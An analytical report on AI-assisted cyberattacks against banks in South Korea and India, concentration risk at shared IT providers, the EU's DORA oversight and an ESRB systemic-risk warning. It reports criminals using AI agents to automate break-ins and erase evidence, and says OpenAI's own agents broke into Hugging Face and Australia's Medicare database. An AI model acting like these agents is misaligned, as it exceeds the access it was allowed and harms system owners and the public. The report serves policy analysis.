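President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without special skills hack with ease. CrowdStrike put part of the responsibility on the banks, and its verdict is the title of Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. The two explanations are compatible, because a weak spot that no skilled hacker would have bothered to look for becomes dangerous when software can look for it everywhere.

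After the attack, South Korean authorities considered easing their rules requiring financial firms to keep internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could defend themselves with AI. The separation makes the networks harder to enter, but it also makes it harder to use AI tools that run on outside computers. The rules are an example of the constraints on defenders that Vujčić described a month later.

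### Stolen payments in India

The reported damage in South Korea was stolen data and some outages, while in India attackers took money. India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, first warned financial firms about the thefts on 9 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). In early November the agency reported a significant escalation and called the campaign "Crafty Falcon". The targets included banks, non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges.

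CERT-In found that the attackers used publicly available AI tools that wrote attack programs, adapted them to the target's responses and did much of the work with little human help. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that some victims had already tried to fix their systems after an earlier warning. In several cases the attackers returned and got in through weaknesses the firm had not fully repaired.

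In other incidents CERT-In described in mid-November, attackers altered business records or approvals, and the firms' legitimate systems then made the payments without raising an alarm. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) adds that in one financially motivated campaign, AI agents cut the time between the break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours.

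That speed makes the attackers' timing more harmful. They increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, so a theft that took only a few hours could be over before security staff returned. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reports that the money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen funds, and was quickly moved on or withdrawn as cash. By the time a bank notices the theft, it may be unable to recover the money.

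CERT-In has not published a total for the losses, and the available figures are hard to compare:

- Jagran's *साइबर ठगों के निशाने पर फाइनेंस कंपनियां* (2026), a report in Hindi, counts more than 650 million rupees that AI-assisted fraudsters took from 12 non-bank lenders around Delhi in three months, or about 54 million each.
- Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, puts small lenders' losses at more than 3 billion rupees and blames Chinese hackers. CERT-In has not attributed the thefts it described in mid-November to any group.
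- EconoTimes' *Indian Banks’ Cyber Claims Estimated Above ₹150 Crore* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 1.5 billion rupees for banks' cyber-insurance claims in the current financial year, whether or not the attackers used AI.

The loss at Spandana Sphoorty, which makes small loans, is much better established. On 2 November the company reported that thieves had moved 78 million rupees from one of its bank accounts to 82 others in a single day. That was more than two-fifths of its consolidated profit for the previous quarter, which was 180 million rupees. But Prokerala's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026), which describes the company's filing, does not mention AI.

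IANS's article on Crafty Falcon lists both Spandana and AU Small Finance Bank. AU was investigating a possible leak of car-loan data from a platform run by its supplier Salesforce, and Prokerala's *AU Small Finance Bank probes alleged data leak* (2026) does not mention AI either. During a wave of AI-assisted attacks, people can easily attribute every theft to AI. The Reserve Bank of India acted before finding out which thefts belonged to the campaign. By 30 October it was asking banks to prove they followed the existing security rules, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026).

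### Suppliers and lists of targets

Attackers can also get data belonging to banks or their customers from other companies. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several criminals who used Claude to break into a technology provider and steal more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. They then posted the data on a public website to press the provider for a ransom. Anthropic suspects that they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

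Other suspected members of the group obtained data from about 200 customers of a software company through a single break-in at that company. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any of the customers was a bank. But the case shows how an attacker can reach many organisations without attacking each one.

The largest claim about financial firms concerns a group called CyberCartel. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that the group used AI agents to automate attacks against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, based on an investigation by one cybersecurity start-up. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* goes further, claiming in its headline that the group stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions.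 Breaching that many would make this by far the most successful campaign described here, whereas an AI agent can attempt 400 attacks in an afternoon.

### A faked video call

AI can also help criminals steal money without breaking into a computer system. Open Magazine describes how a fraudster might use a fake video of a senior manager to tell an employee to transfer money. This happened at the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup in early 2024. An employee joined a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues, and then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office, and Arup later said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

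Arup's loss was more than twenty times Spandana's, and patching would not have prevented it. The defence is to require staff to confirm large payments by calling a number they already have, even if they recognise the face on the screen. Although Arup is not a bank, banks need the same rule for their own staff. When a customer's employee orders such a transfer, the bank may also have the last chance to stop it, which is difficult because the employee is authorised to order it.

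### How strong the evidence is

Investigators can confirm that a theft took place without knowing whether AI helped. The table grades the evidence for AI's role in each attack, which is often weaker than the evidence that the attack happened.

| Evidence that AI played a large part | Case | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by an investigator | South Korean banks | CrowdStrike read the attacker's files, and investigators found traces of ARTEX |
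| Confirmed by an investigator | Crafty Falcon, India | CERT-In's investigation |
| Confirmed by an investigator | Arup | Hong Kong police |
| Reported by one company | Espionage campaign of 2025 | Anthropic's records |
| Reported by one company | Suspected ShinyHunters members | Anthropic's records |
| Reported by one company | CyberCartel | A security start-up |
| Merely suspected | Spandana Sphoorty | It happened during the Indian campaign |
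| Merely suspected | AI agents at US banks | Banks noticed the agents, but their purpose is unclear |

The US case may not be an attack. Hale (2026), in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, reported the discovery in October, and Marcus (2026), in *Breaking news*, wrote that the banks were "taking hits" from AI agents. But the agents may have been AI assistants whose users gave them a password and asked them to do something like check a balance. Banks have reason to worry about these assistants as well as thieves' agents, because they may be unable to tell them apart.

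Some of the firmest evidence of AI agents breaking into real systems comes from incidents that involved no criminals. OpenAI disclosed in July that its own agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Australian officials said the company's agents had hacked the database of Medicare, the public health insurer. The evidence is firm because a developer can check what its agents did, and OpenAI, which apologised to Australia's parliament, had little to gain from claiming the Medicare breach. Neither case involved a bank, but both show that agents can break into important systems outside test environments.

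### How often, and how badly, banks are hit

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures show that misuse is common, but not how many attacks took place. One criminal may have had several accounts, and many users may never have reached a victim. They also cover only one developer, and Anthropic says the cases it describes in detail are not typical.

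The published cases probably miss many attacks, as the ECB's attack records do. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, and CrowdStrike could read the Korean attacker's files because they were open to anyone. A careful criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer avoids both kinds of discovery. India's cybercrime centre also warned that attackers were using AI agents to erase evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). Cases where someone wrongly blames AI for an ordinary theft are probably less common than missed attacks but get more publicity.

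The harm to banks has so far been moderate. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) describes isolated incidents as unlikely to threaten financial stability. A systemic episode would require simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on several banks, or on providers that many of them use. Neither the Korean nor the Indian attack met all three conditions. The Korean attacker hit several banks within days but mainly took data, and there is no sign that the banks were unable to make payments for long. The Indian campaign lasted for weeks, but the reported losses are small for a national financial system.

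In spring 2026, Banco de España saw no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos. The attacks that autumn do not refute that assessment, but they make simultaneous attacks harder to dismiss.

Eight months have passed since Anthropic announced Mythos, too short a time to learn much from the absence of a disaster. If AI-assisted attacks caused a systemic crisis once every five years on average, the chance of eight months without one would be about 88%. If they caused one every fifty years, it would be 99%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely in April should now give the lower one a probability of only 53%.

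Even that small shift may be too large, because attackers have mostly used models weaker than the best ones. In its 2026 report, which covers a period ending in August, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The quiet months are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if criminals got hold of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. The thefts don't prove that a disaster is coming either, because copying a customer list or diverting a payment takes different skills from shutting down a country's payment system.

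## Failures at shared IT providers and Europe's oversight of them

The second half of Vujčić's warning was about banks' reliance on a few outside companies. An attacker who wants to disrupt many banks at once may do better to attack a company they all use, and an accident at such a company can have the same effect. Three days before he spoke, Microsoft ended an outage of almost 24 hours in its email service, which had disrupted work at banks and exchanges on several continents.

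That outage was one of four large failures at shared providers since July 2024. One was an attack and three were accidents. There is no evidence that AI played a part in any of them.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an intrusion. Falcon needs deep access to the operating system to catch attackers who try to hide, so a mistake in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers new data for recognising attacks. Falcon tried to read a 21st value where only 20 existed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its checking software had let the faulty file through.

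The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed, less than 1% of the total. After ten days, about 99% of the computers running Falcon were back online.

Customers of the South African bank Capitec and some customers of Commonwealth Bank in Australia had trouble making payments. The London Stock Exchange's news service malfunctioned, but trading continued. The harm was limited because CrowdStrike found the cause within hours and the fault destroyed no data. Banks could trust what was on the computers they repaired, which they could not do after a destructive attack.

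Many of the computers that crashed were on their owners' premises, so a bank that rents no computing power can still share a point of failure with its competitors. Some cautious customers had set Falcon to stay one version behind, but the setting did not cover this kind of file, so they received it at the same time as everyone else.

### C-Edge, July 2024

Twelve days later, a ransomware attack hit C-Edge Technologies, which ran banking systems for small Indian banks. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates the country's main retail payment systems, disconnected C-Edge from those systems to keep the attack from spreading. Reuters reported that this affected nearly 300 small banks. Their customers could not use the payment systems until the corporation reconnected C-Edge the next day, after a security review.

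The disconnection caused much of the disruption, but it also contained the attack. The disruption was acceptable because the banks were so small, handling only about 0.5% of India's payment volumes according to one of Reuters' sources. An operator would face a much harder decision if it had to cut off half the country's payments to protect the rest.

The security company CloudSEK traced the attack to a badly configured server at a firm that worked with C-Edge, the banks' supplier. Many of the banks had probably never assessed that firm.

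### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage on 20 October 2025 that began in its data centres in Northern Virginia. Computers find each other through a directory that translates names into numerical addresses. Two copies of an AWS program that maintains this directory interfered with each other and left the entry for an important database service empty. The database was still running, but other systems could no longer find it.

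AWS restored the entry in less than three hours. By then, other services that relied on the database had failed or built up backlogs, and everything took about 15 hours to return to normal. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the broker Robinhood and the payment app Venmo had problems, as did customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, three British banks in the same group, although the fault was on another continent. AWS runs some functions for the whole world from Virginia, so a European bank can depend on those data centres even if it keeps its data in Europe.

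The fault did not disable AWS's data centres elsewhere. Firms that had prepared to run their services from another region could keep working if nothing they needed for the switch was in Virginia.

### Microsoft, November 2026

The Microsoft outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, could not reach their mailboxes. The outage also affected the calls and meetings app Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. Its severity varied by region and time.

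Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that handle incoming email connections. The defect was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and believes the servers would have handled the load without the defect.

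According to Microsoft's preliminary review, the faulty software had been running since July, and more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026). When some servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to others. This usually keeps a service running, but here it probably added load to servers with the same defect.

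Trading continued, but the related paperwork piled up. Email worked for only some employees at Barclays and Deutsche Bank, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. ING told clients to contact it by other means, and the exchange operators Euronext and Nasdaq reported email problems. A strategist at BNP Paribas's asset management arm in Tokyo said unconfirmed trades were causing problems for settlement, when money and securities change hands. Traders in Singapore said some banks had been unable to complete funding transactions, which is closer to the kind of problem that worries central banks.

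Staff fell back on phone calls, WhatsApp and fax, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft outage disrupts global financial markets and trading desks* (2026). In London, traders could use Bloomberg's chat service, but bankers who advise companies had relied on Outlook and Teams for almost everything, according to Butcher, in *Bankers struck by Outlook outage*. Their banks had also told them not to use unauthorised channels such as Gmail. Banks have good reasons for such rules, including record-keeping, but they should approve a backup channel before an outage.

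Markets stayed calm, and futures on the main US share index barely moved. A longer outage might have made it harder to buy and sell, because one London broker expected firms to become less willing to trade until automatic processing returned.

Many people suspected AI, partly because US air traffic control and several American banks had problems within days of the outage (Tangermann, *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?*, 2026). Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause and knew of no malicious activity (The Straits Times, *Microsoft Outlook, Teams outage eases after over a day; recovery timeline uncertain*, 2026). Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in denying that AI was to blame, but its explanation is detailed, and ordinary software defects have caused similar outages for decades.

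### How dependent euro area banks are

An ECB study for its November *Financial Stability Review* found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside provider. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that the data run from the start of 2025 to September 2026, so they do not include the Microsoft outage. Malicious actions made up a relatively small share of major incidents, most incidents had limited impact, and none has become systemic in euro area banking.

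"Cyber incidents" here include serious accidental IT failures, which banks have also reported since the EU's IT-risk law, DORA, took effect in January 2025. This helps explain why attacks account for so few of the incidents.

*Outsourcing é um risco sistémico financeiro maior do que fraudes, alerta BCE* (Barros, 2026) concludes in its headline that outsourcing is a bigger systemic risk than fraud. The figures do not quite support this, because they count incidents and do not measure the damage. A two-hour card system failure counts as much as an attack that wipes a bank's records. One outage at a shared provider may also be counted twenty times if twenty banks report it.

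The EU's first annual report on incidents under DORA gives a higher share. It attributes a third of IT failures to outside providers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). DORA also covers insurers, investment firms and exchanges, which may explain part of the difference. Both figures imply that most incidents begin inside the financial firms.

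The share of incidents is also a poor guide to how many banks would fail together. To estimate that, authorities need to know how many banks use the same provider, what they use it for and how quickly they could leave. The ECB's public statements on this are less precise. Anneli Tuominen, a member of its Supervisory Board, said that banks depend on "a handful" of cloud companies and that some of the critical functions they outsource are difficult or impossible to replace. *Improving banks' resilience to hybrid threats* (Tuominen, 2025) gives no figure for the banks or the functions. According to the ECB's study, much of the outsourcing goes to a few large providers outside the EU.

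Authorities can learn more about which financial firms rely on which IT providers from the registers DORA requires. Each firm has to list its contracts with outside IT providers, state which ones support critical functions, and assess how easily it could replace those providers. The registers also help the EU decide which providers to oversee.

### How DORA's oversight works

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate certain providers as critical under four criteria:

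- how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the provider for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace the provider, including the difficulty of moving data elsewhere

A provider has six weeks to object before the decision becomes final. One that the ESAs have not chosen can ask for designation.

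The ESAs published the first list on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies:

- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP
- **Consulting and IT services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Telecommunications:** Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange
- **Data centres:** Equinix and InterXion
- **Financial data and software:** Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business

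Bloomberg, whose chat service helped London's traders during the Microsoft outage, is also on the list of critical providers. A fallback can therefore be another critical provider, which works as long as the two do not fail at the same time.

| Provider | What happened | Duration | On the first list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Faulty update | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days of repairs | No |
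| C-Edge | Ransomware | About a day without payment systems | No |
| Amazon Web Services | Directory error | About 15 hours | Yes |
| Microsoft | Hidden defect under heavy load | 23 hours 50 minutes | Yes |

C-Edge has no obvious reason to be on a European list, but a similar company in the EU might also escape oversight. DORA exempts providers from this oversight if they work in only one member state, for financial firms active only there. If such a company served 300 small savings banks, the banks' customers would depend on national authorities and each bank's own checks. CrowdStrike's absence from the list is more surprising, because its failure did more visible damage worldwide than either of the cloud outages. The criteria measure how much financial firms rely on a provider for critical functions, and a bank may not recognize that it relies on a security program in this way until the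 program crashes the computers that run those functions.

Each critical provider has a Lead Overseer, which is one of the three ESAs. The role goes to the ESA responsible for the type of firm that holds the most assets among the provider's financial customers. If that type is banks, the European Banking Authority leads. The ECB contributes staff to the joint teams that examine the providers.

The Lead Overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. It can also recommend changes to a provider's security, contracts or use of subcontractors. If a provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of annual turnover, or about €1 billion for a company with a turnover of €200 billion.

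But this penalty does not apply to a provider that cooperates with the inspection and then rejects the recommendations. The provider has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not. If its explanation is inadequate, the overseer can make the refusal public. Any further pressure has to come through the provider's customers. As a last resort, bank supervisors, including the ECB, can order banks to suspend their use of a service or end a contract.

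The threat to order banks off a provider is least credible where they depend on it most. Suppose 60 large banks run their payments on one cloud service and need two years to move. Ordering them to leave next month would cause the disruption that the rules are meant to prevent, and the provider knows this. Supervisors could instead order a gradual exit or forbid new contracts, and a large provider would not want to lose business or damage its reputation. Still, supervisors have less bargaining power than the text of the law suggests.

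A critical provider from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation for European financial firms to keep using it. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object. These conditions would apply after a fault like the one in Virginia, where the systems a European inspector most needs to see are outside the EU.

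*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, the ESAs' statement of 31 July 2026, reports that the overseers asked relevant critical providers how they were handling the new AI models' cyber capabilities. The overseers used the answers to help set their priorities for 2027, when they expect to examine how well prepared the providers are. This order of work is sensible but slow. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, it would grow almost sixfold in a year.

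### Does concentration make banks safer?

The best reply to Vujčić's warning is that large providers are better at running and defending computers than most banks are, partly because they can afford specialists that a medium-sized bank cannot. The ECB's study accepts much of this, noting that large providers may have privileged access to frontier models, as American technology companies did with Claude Mythos, and the expertise to use them to protect their customers.

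Banks that run their own systems have failures too. In the week of the speech, JPMorgan Chase delayed some transactions because of a software bug in hardware on its own premises. U.S. Bank's systems were not directly affected, but it warned that payments involving another institution might be late. A failure at one bank can therefore disrupt others even if they don't share a provider.

A calculation with invented figures shows why both sides can be right. Suppose 100 banks of equal size run their own systems, and each is down for two days a year, at times unrelated to the others. If they all move to one shared provider, each is down for only half a day a year, but all 100 are down at the same time.

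| Arrangement | Bank-days lost per year | Banks down together | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | 200 | Rarely five or more | About 310 |
| Two shared providers, 50 banks each | 50 | 50 | About 2,500 |
| One shared provider | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

Moving to a shared provider cuts total downtime by three-quarters, so the average customer is better off. But all 100 banks are then down together for half a day a year, whereas with separate systems five or more are down at once for only about two hours a year.

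The harm score is based on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the number of banks down at once, so ten banks down together count as 100 times as harmful as one. When one bank is down, its customers can often pay from an account elsewhere or borrow from another bank, but they can do neither when every bank is down. On this assumption, the single provider does about 16 times as much harm as the separate systems, despite its shorter total downtime. It would do less harm than they do only if it were down for less than 45 minutes a year.

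If harm grew only in proportion to the number of banks affected, the single provider would clearly be the better choice. So the disagreement is largely about how much worse it is for banks to fail together, which nobody has measured well. The ECB and the ESRB have good reason to assume it is much worse, because their job is to prevent rare events that harm the whole economy. The head of IT at one bank can reasonably care more about that bank's average downtime and choose the cloud.

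The calculation in the table makes separate systems look too safe because it treats their failures as more independent than they are. Banks that run their own computers often buy the same software, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. Leaving the cloud would remove only some shared points of failure.

It also understates the risk from shared providers, because it covers only accidents. Software defects cause outages at random times, but an attacker can choose the provider that serves the most banks and a day when markets are already under stress. A well-defended provider is harder to break into, but an attacker who succeeds gains far more, especially if the attacker is a government that wants to cause disruption. In all four failures, the provider restored its service or withdrew the fault within about a day. Attackers who destroyed a cloud provider's backups could keep banks offline for much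 longer.

Using two providers halves the harm score in the table without increasing the time lost. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that European clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, are already under pressure to spread their cloud services across more vendors. A firm that wants to switch between two clouds has to build and test its systems for both, which is expensive, and the switching mechanism can fail. Using two clouds probably makes sense for a clearing house or a large bank's payment system, but much less for a small bank's personnel records.

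For most banks, a cheaper improvement is to keep a basic fallback that does not depend on the main provider. The ESAs suggest keeping backups from facing the same risks as the primary systems, and planning for several systems to fail at once. The ECB recommends mapping suppliers to find the ones that many banks share, and testing emergency plans jointly. It also suggests that the public keep enough cash, which would still work if every cloud provider were down.

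The concern extends beyond Europe. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, asked technology providers as well as financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

### The complaint about slow patching

On 3 December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on "poor patching by big tech" and to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the threat.

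Major technology companies are fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but they can still leave a dangerous one open for months. Until it is fixed, a bank that uses the software can do little except switch off the affected function or put another barrier in front of it. With cloud services, the bank depends even more on the provider, which installs the patches itself. This is an advantage if the provider is quick, because customers have nothing to install.

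DORA already lists the roll-out of patches among the subjects on which a Lead Overseer can make recommendations to a critical provider. An overseer could ask how long the provider takes to fix serious flaws, compare that with its competitors' times and recommend a deadline. The provider could refuse, as it can with any recommendation, but it would have to explain its reasons to the overseer.

Pushing providers to move faster also risks outages like the one caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update. A provider can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a small group of computers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have waited a few hours longer for the new protection. Such a delay was easy to accept when attackers needed weeks to exploit a newly patched flaw, but it becomes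 harder to accept if, as the ESRB expects, they need only hours.

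## The ESRB's warning and how one attack could spread through the financial system

None of the four failures at shared providers led to a financial crisis. In summer 2026 the ESRB warned that AI had made wider, more damaging disruptions more likely. Whether such a disruption would become systemic depends largely on whether other banks still receive the payments they are expecting.

### The warning

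The ESRB's General Board, which brings together central bankers and financial supervisors from across the EU, assesses the main risks every quarter. It rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's press release of 7 July. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos between the two ratings. The higher rating shows that the board's members were more worried, but the ESRB gave no probability of a crisis with either rating.

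The ESRB's Board adopted its warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The warning is not binding and, unlike an ESRB recommendation, does not require authorities under EU law to report what they have done or justify doing nothing. It is "of a general nature", so it singles out no country or authority. The ESRB needs two-thirds of the votes cast to make a warning public, so publication had broad support among the voting members.

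The ESRB wrote the warning mainly for its members, who include the authorities that supervise banks and oversee payment systems. It wants them to take the new models into account in their supervision, protect the most important payment and settlement systems, and make sure the boards of financial firms plan and pay for better defences. It also wants the EU to arrange timely access to new models for all member states and all types of financial firm, because access for only a few would fragment the single market. The ESRB's General Board reassesses the danger every quarter and may take further action.

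### Why the ESRB expects a lasting increase in risk

In the accompanying report, the ESRB calls the change a "structural increase" in systemic cyber risk. In the warning itself, it says more cautiously that a permanent increase could follow if the risks materialise at many institutions at once. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, so "structural" probably means a difficult transition of several years.

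Its main argument is that the financial system has been able to absorb attacks because they rarely succeed and seldom overlap. A calculation with invented figures shows how more frequent attacks could change that. If each of 100 banks loses one day in 10,000 to an attack (about one day every 27 years) and the attacks are unrelated, two or more banks will be down on the same day about once in 56 years. If attacks become ten times as common but remain unrelated, this will happen on one or two days a year, almost a hundred times as often.

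Shared software, cloud companies and open-source components make overlaps even more likely. DORA's registers of IT contracts should help authorities find them, but the ESRB notes that the registers may miss suppliers further down the supply chain and that some firms do not have to keep one.

Smaller institutions are a concern because much of the cost of defence is fixed. A security team that costs €5 million a year takes 0.25% of revenue at a bank that earns €2 billion, but 10% at one that earns €50 million. Small banks also find it harder to hire specialists. One small bank's failure would rarely threaten the system by itself, but several in a row could make people doubt similar banks.

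Attackers could also include hostile governments, which may want to disrupt payments rather than steal money. The ESRB thinks a foreign power could use AI models to put direct pressure on the EU financial system, while restrictions on access to such models leave European banks less able to respond. This part of the argument is the most out of date, because access has become easier since the ESRB finished its analysis.

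### Three hypothetical scenarios

The report ends with three scenarios in order of severity. The ESRB does not estimate how likely they are or present them as predictions.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI models against small banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies. Models with limited capabilities are for sale on the dark web, though some may be ordinary models under a new name. Most banks lose little, but the authorities have to resolve one failing bank, and some crypto companies go bankrupt after attackers steal or erase their data. Customers of small banks then move their deposits to larger ones, fearing their own bank will be next. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which makes borrowing more expensive for them and drives more money away.

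The thefts from small Indian lenders in autumn 2026 resemble the first stage of this scenario. The later stages depend on how depositors react. The ESRB does not mention that EU countries guarantee deposits of up to €100,000 per person at each bank. Most households would therefore have little reason to move their money, though companies with millions in an account would have much more reason to do so.

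The next scenario is about spying. A few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss them as noise. The ECB sees more sophisticated attacks but remains convinced that nobody has got in. Foreign competitors receive the banks' plans and use them to win business, so EU banks gradually lose profits and market share.

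Payments would work normally throughout, so this would be a serious economic loss but hardly a financial crisis. The greater danger may be that a spy with access to a bank's systems can later decide to disrupt them.

Only the third scenario clearly ends in systemic damage:

1. A hostile state obtains a frontier model. Analysts learn that the model may leak within months, but wrongly expect the state to use it mainly against defence companies, energy and water supplies.
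2. The state instead looks for ways into the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems. It also prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public.
3. The operators of these systems detect some intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones. They have no EU-wide arrangement for sharing the traces that such attacks leave.
4. The state can no longer hide its use of the model and fears that the model will leak. It brings its plans forward, attacks several core systems at once and starts the disinformation campaign.
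5. It leaks the model to criminals and activists, who launch their own attacks.
6. The operators' backup arrangements cannot cope, and the disruption does severe damage to the financial sector.

The ESRB assumes the last step, which matters most. The scenario does not specify how long the systems are down, how much money fails to arrive or what the central banks do. European authorities might also find out more in time than the scenario allows. Economists have tried to estimate some of the missing figures from real payment records.

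### How one bank can leave others short of cash

Banks make large payments to each other by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. Only the sender has to give an instruction, so if an attack disables a bank's computers, the bank still receives money from other banks but cannot send it on. Economists call such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

In this invented example, four banks have to make the following payments in a day, in billions of euros:

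| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | – | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Bank B | 25 | – | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Bank C | 20 | 5 | – | 5 | 30 |
| Bank D | 15 | 0 | 0 | – | 15 |

On a normal day each bank receives as much as it sends, so its balance is the same in the evening as in the morning. Then attackers stop Bank A from sending.

| Bank | Morning balance | Evening, others pay everything | Evening, others stop paying A |
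|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 15 | −15 | 10 |
| C | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| D | 25 | 15 | 30 |

The four balances still add up to €75 billion, but too much of the money is stuck at Bank A, so B and C cannot make all their payments. B was not attacked, but if it holds back the €10 billion it owes C in response, C's shortage grows from €5 billion to €15 billion.

The central bank can prevent this by lending €15 billion to B and €5 billion to C. Both can repay the loans once A recovers and sends what it owes. The other banks could also stop paying A, which would leave all of them with enough cash. But A's customers, already unable to send €60 billion through A, would then also not receive the €60 billion due to them.

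If A is still down on the second day and the same payments fall due again, the loans needed rise from €20 billion to €70 billion, because B and C have already used up their own balances.

### The New York Fed's estimates

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, did a similar calculation using real payments from 2018 on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which handled about $2.8 trillion a day. For each day, they removed all payments sent by one of the five most active banks and worked out how much cash the other banks would have had that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell well outside its usual range, meaning more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

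An attack on one of the five banks impaired only 6% of the other institutions on average. But these included some of the largest banks, so together they held about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the affected share of the network at 31%.

Both estimates show how far the cash shortage would spread before anyone responded. An impaired bank has much less cash than usual, but it may still have plenty, or own bonds that it can sell or borrow against, so neither figure means that a third of the American banking system would fail.

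The result depends heavily on the target, the timing and the length of the outage. These are the findings from the 2020 study, in its revised version:

| Change to the scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| The attack comes on a predictably busy day | About 11% more impact than on an average day |
| The attacker knows when the target makes its largest payments | About 25% more impact |
| The attack comes on the worst possible day | About 63% more impact |
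| An important shared provider fails instead of one bank | Banks with 60% of assets are impaired on average |
| The outage lasts five days instead of one | The total cash shortage grows from $122 billion to $1 trillion |

Some of the assumptions exaggerate the danger. The attacked bank sends no payments at all, although real banks have backup methods, and the central bank does not step in. But the assumption that other banks keep paying as usual, even when the money they expect does not arrive, makes the main estimate too low. When Eisenbach and colleagues let banks hold back payments to protect themselves, the share of impaired banks hardly rose, but the missing payments could exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP. That total does not measure lost output, because many large payments settle trades in securities.

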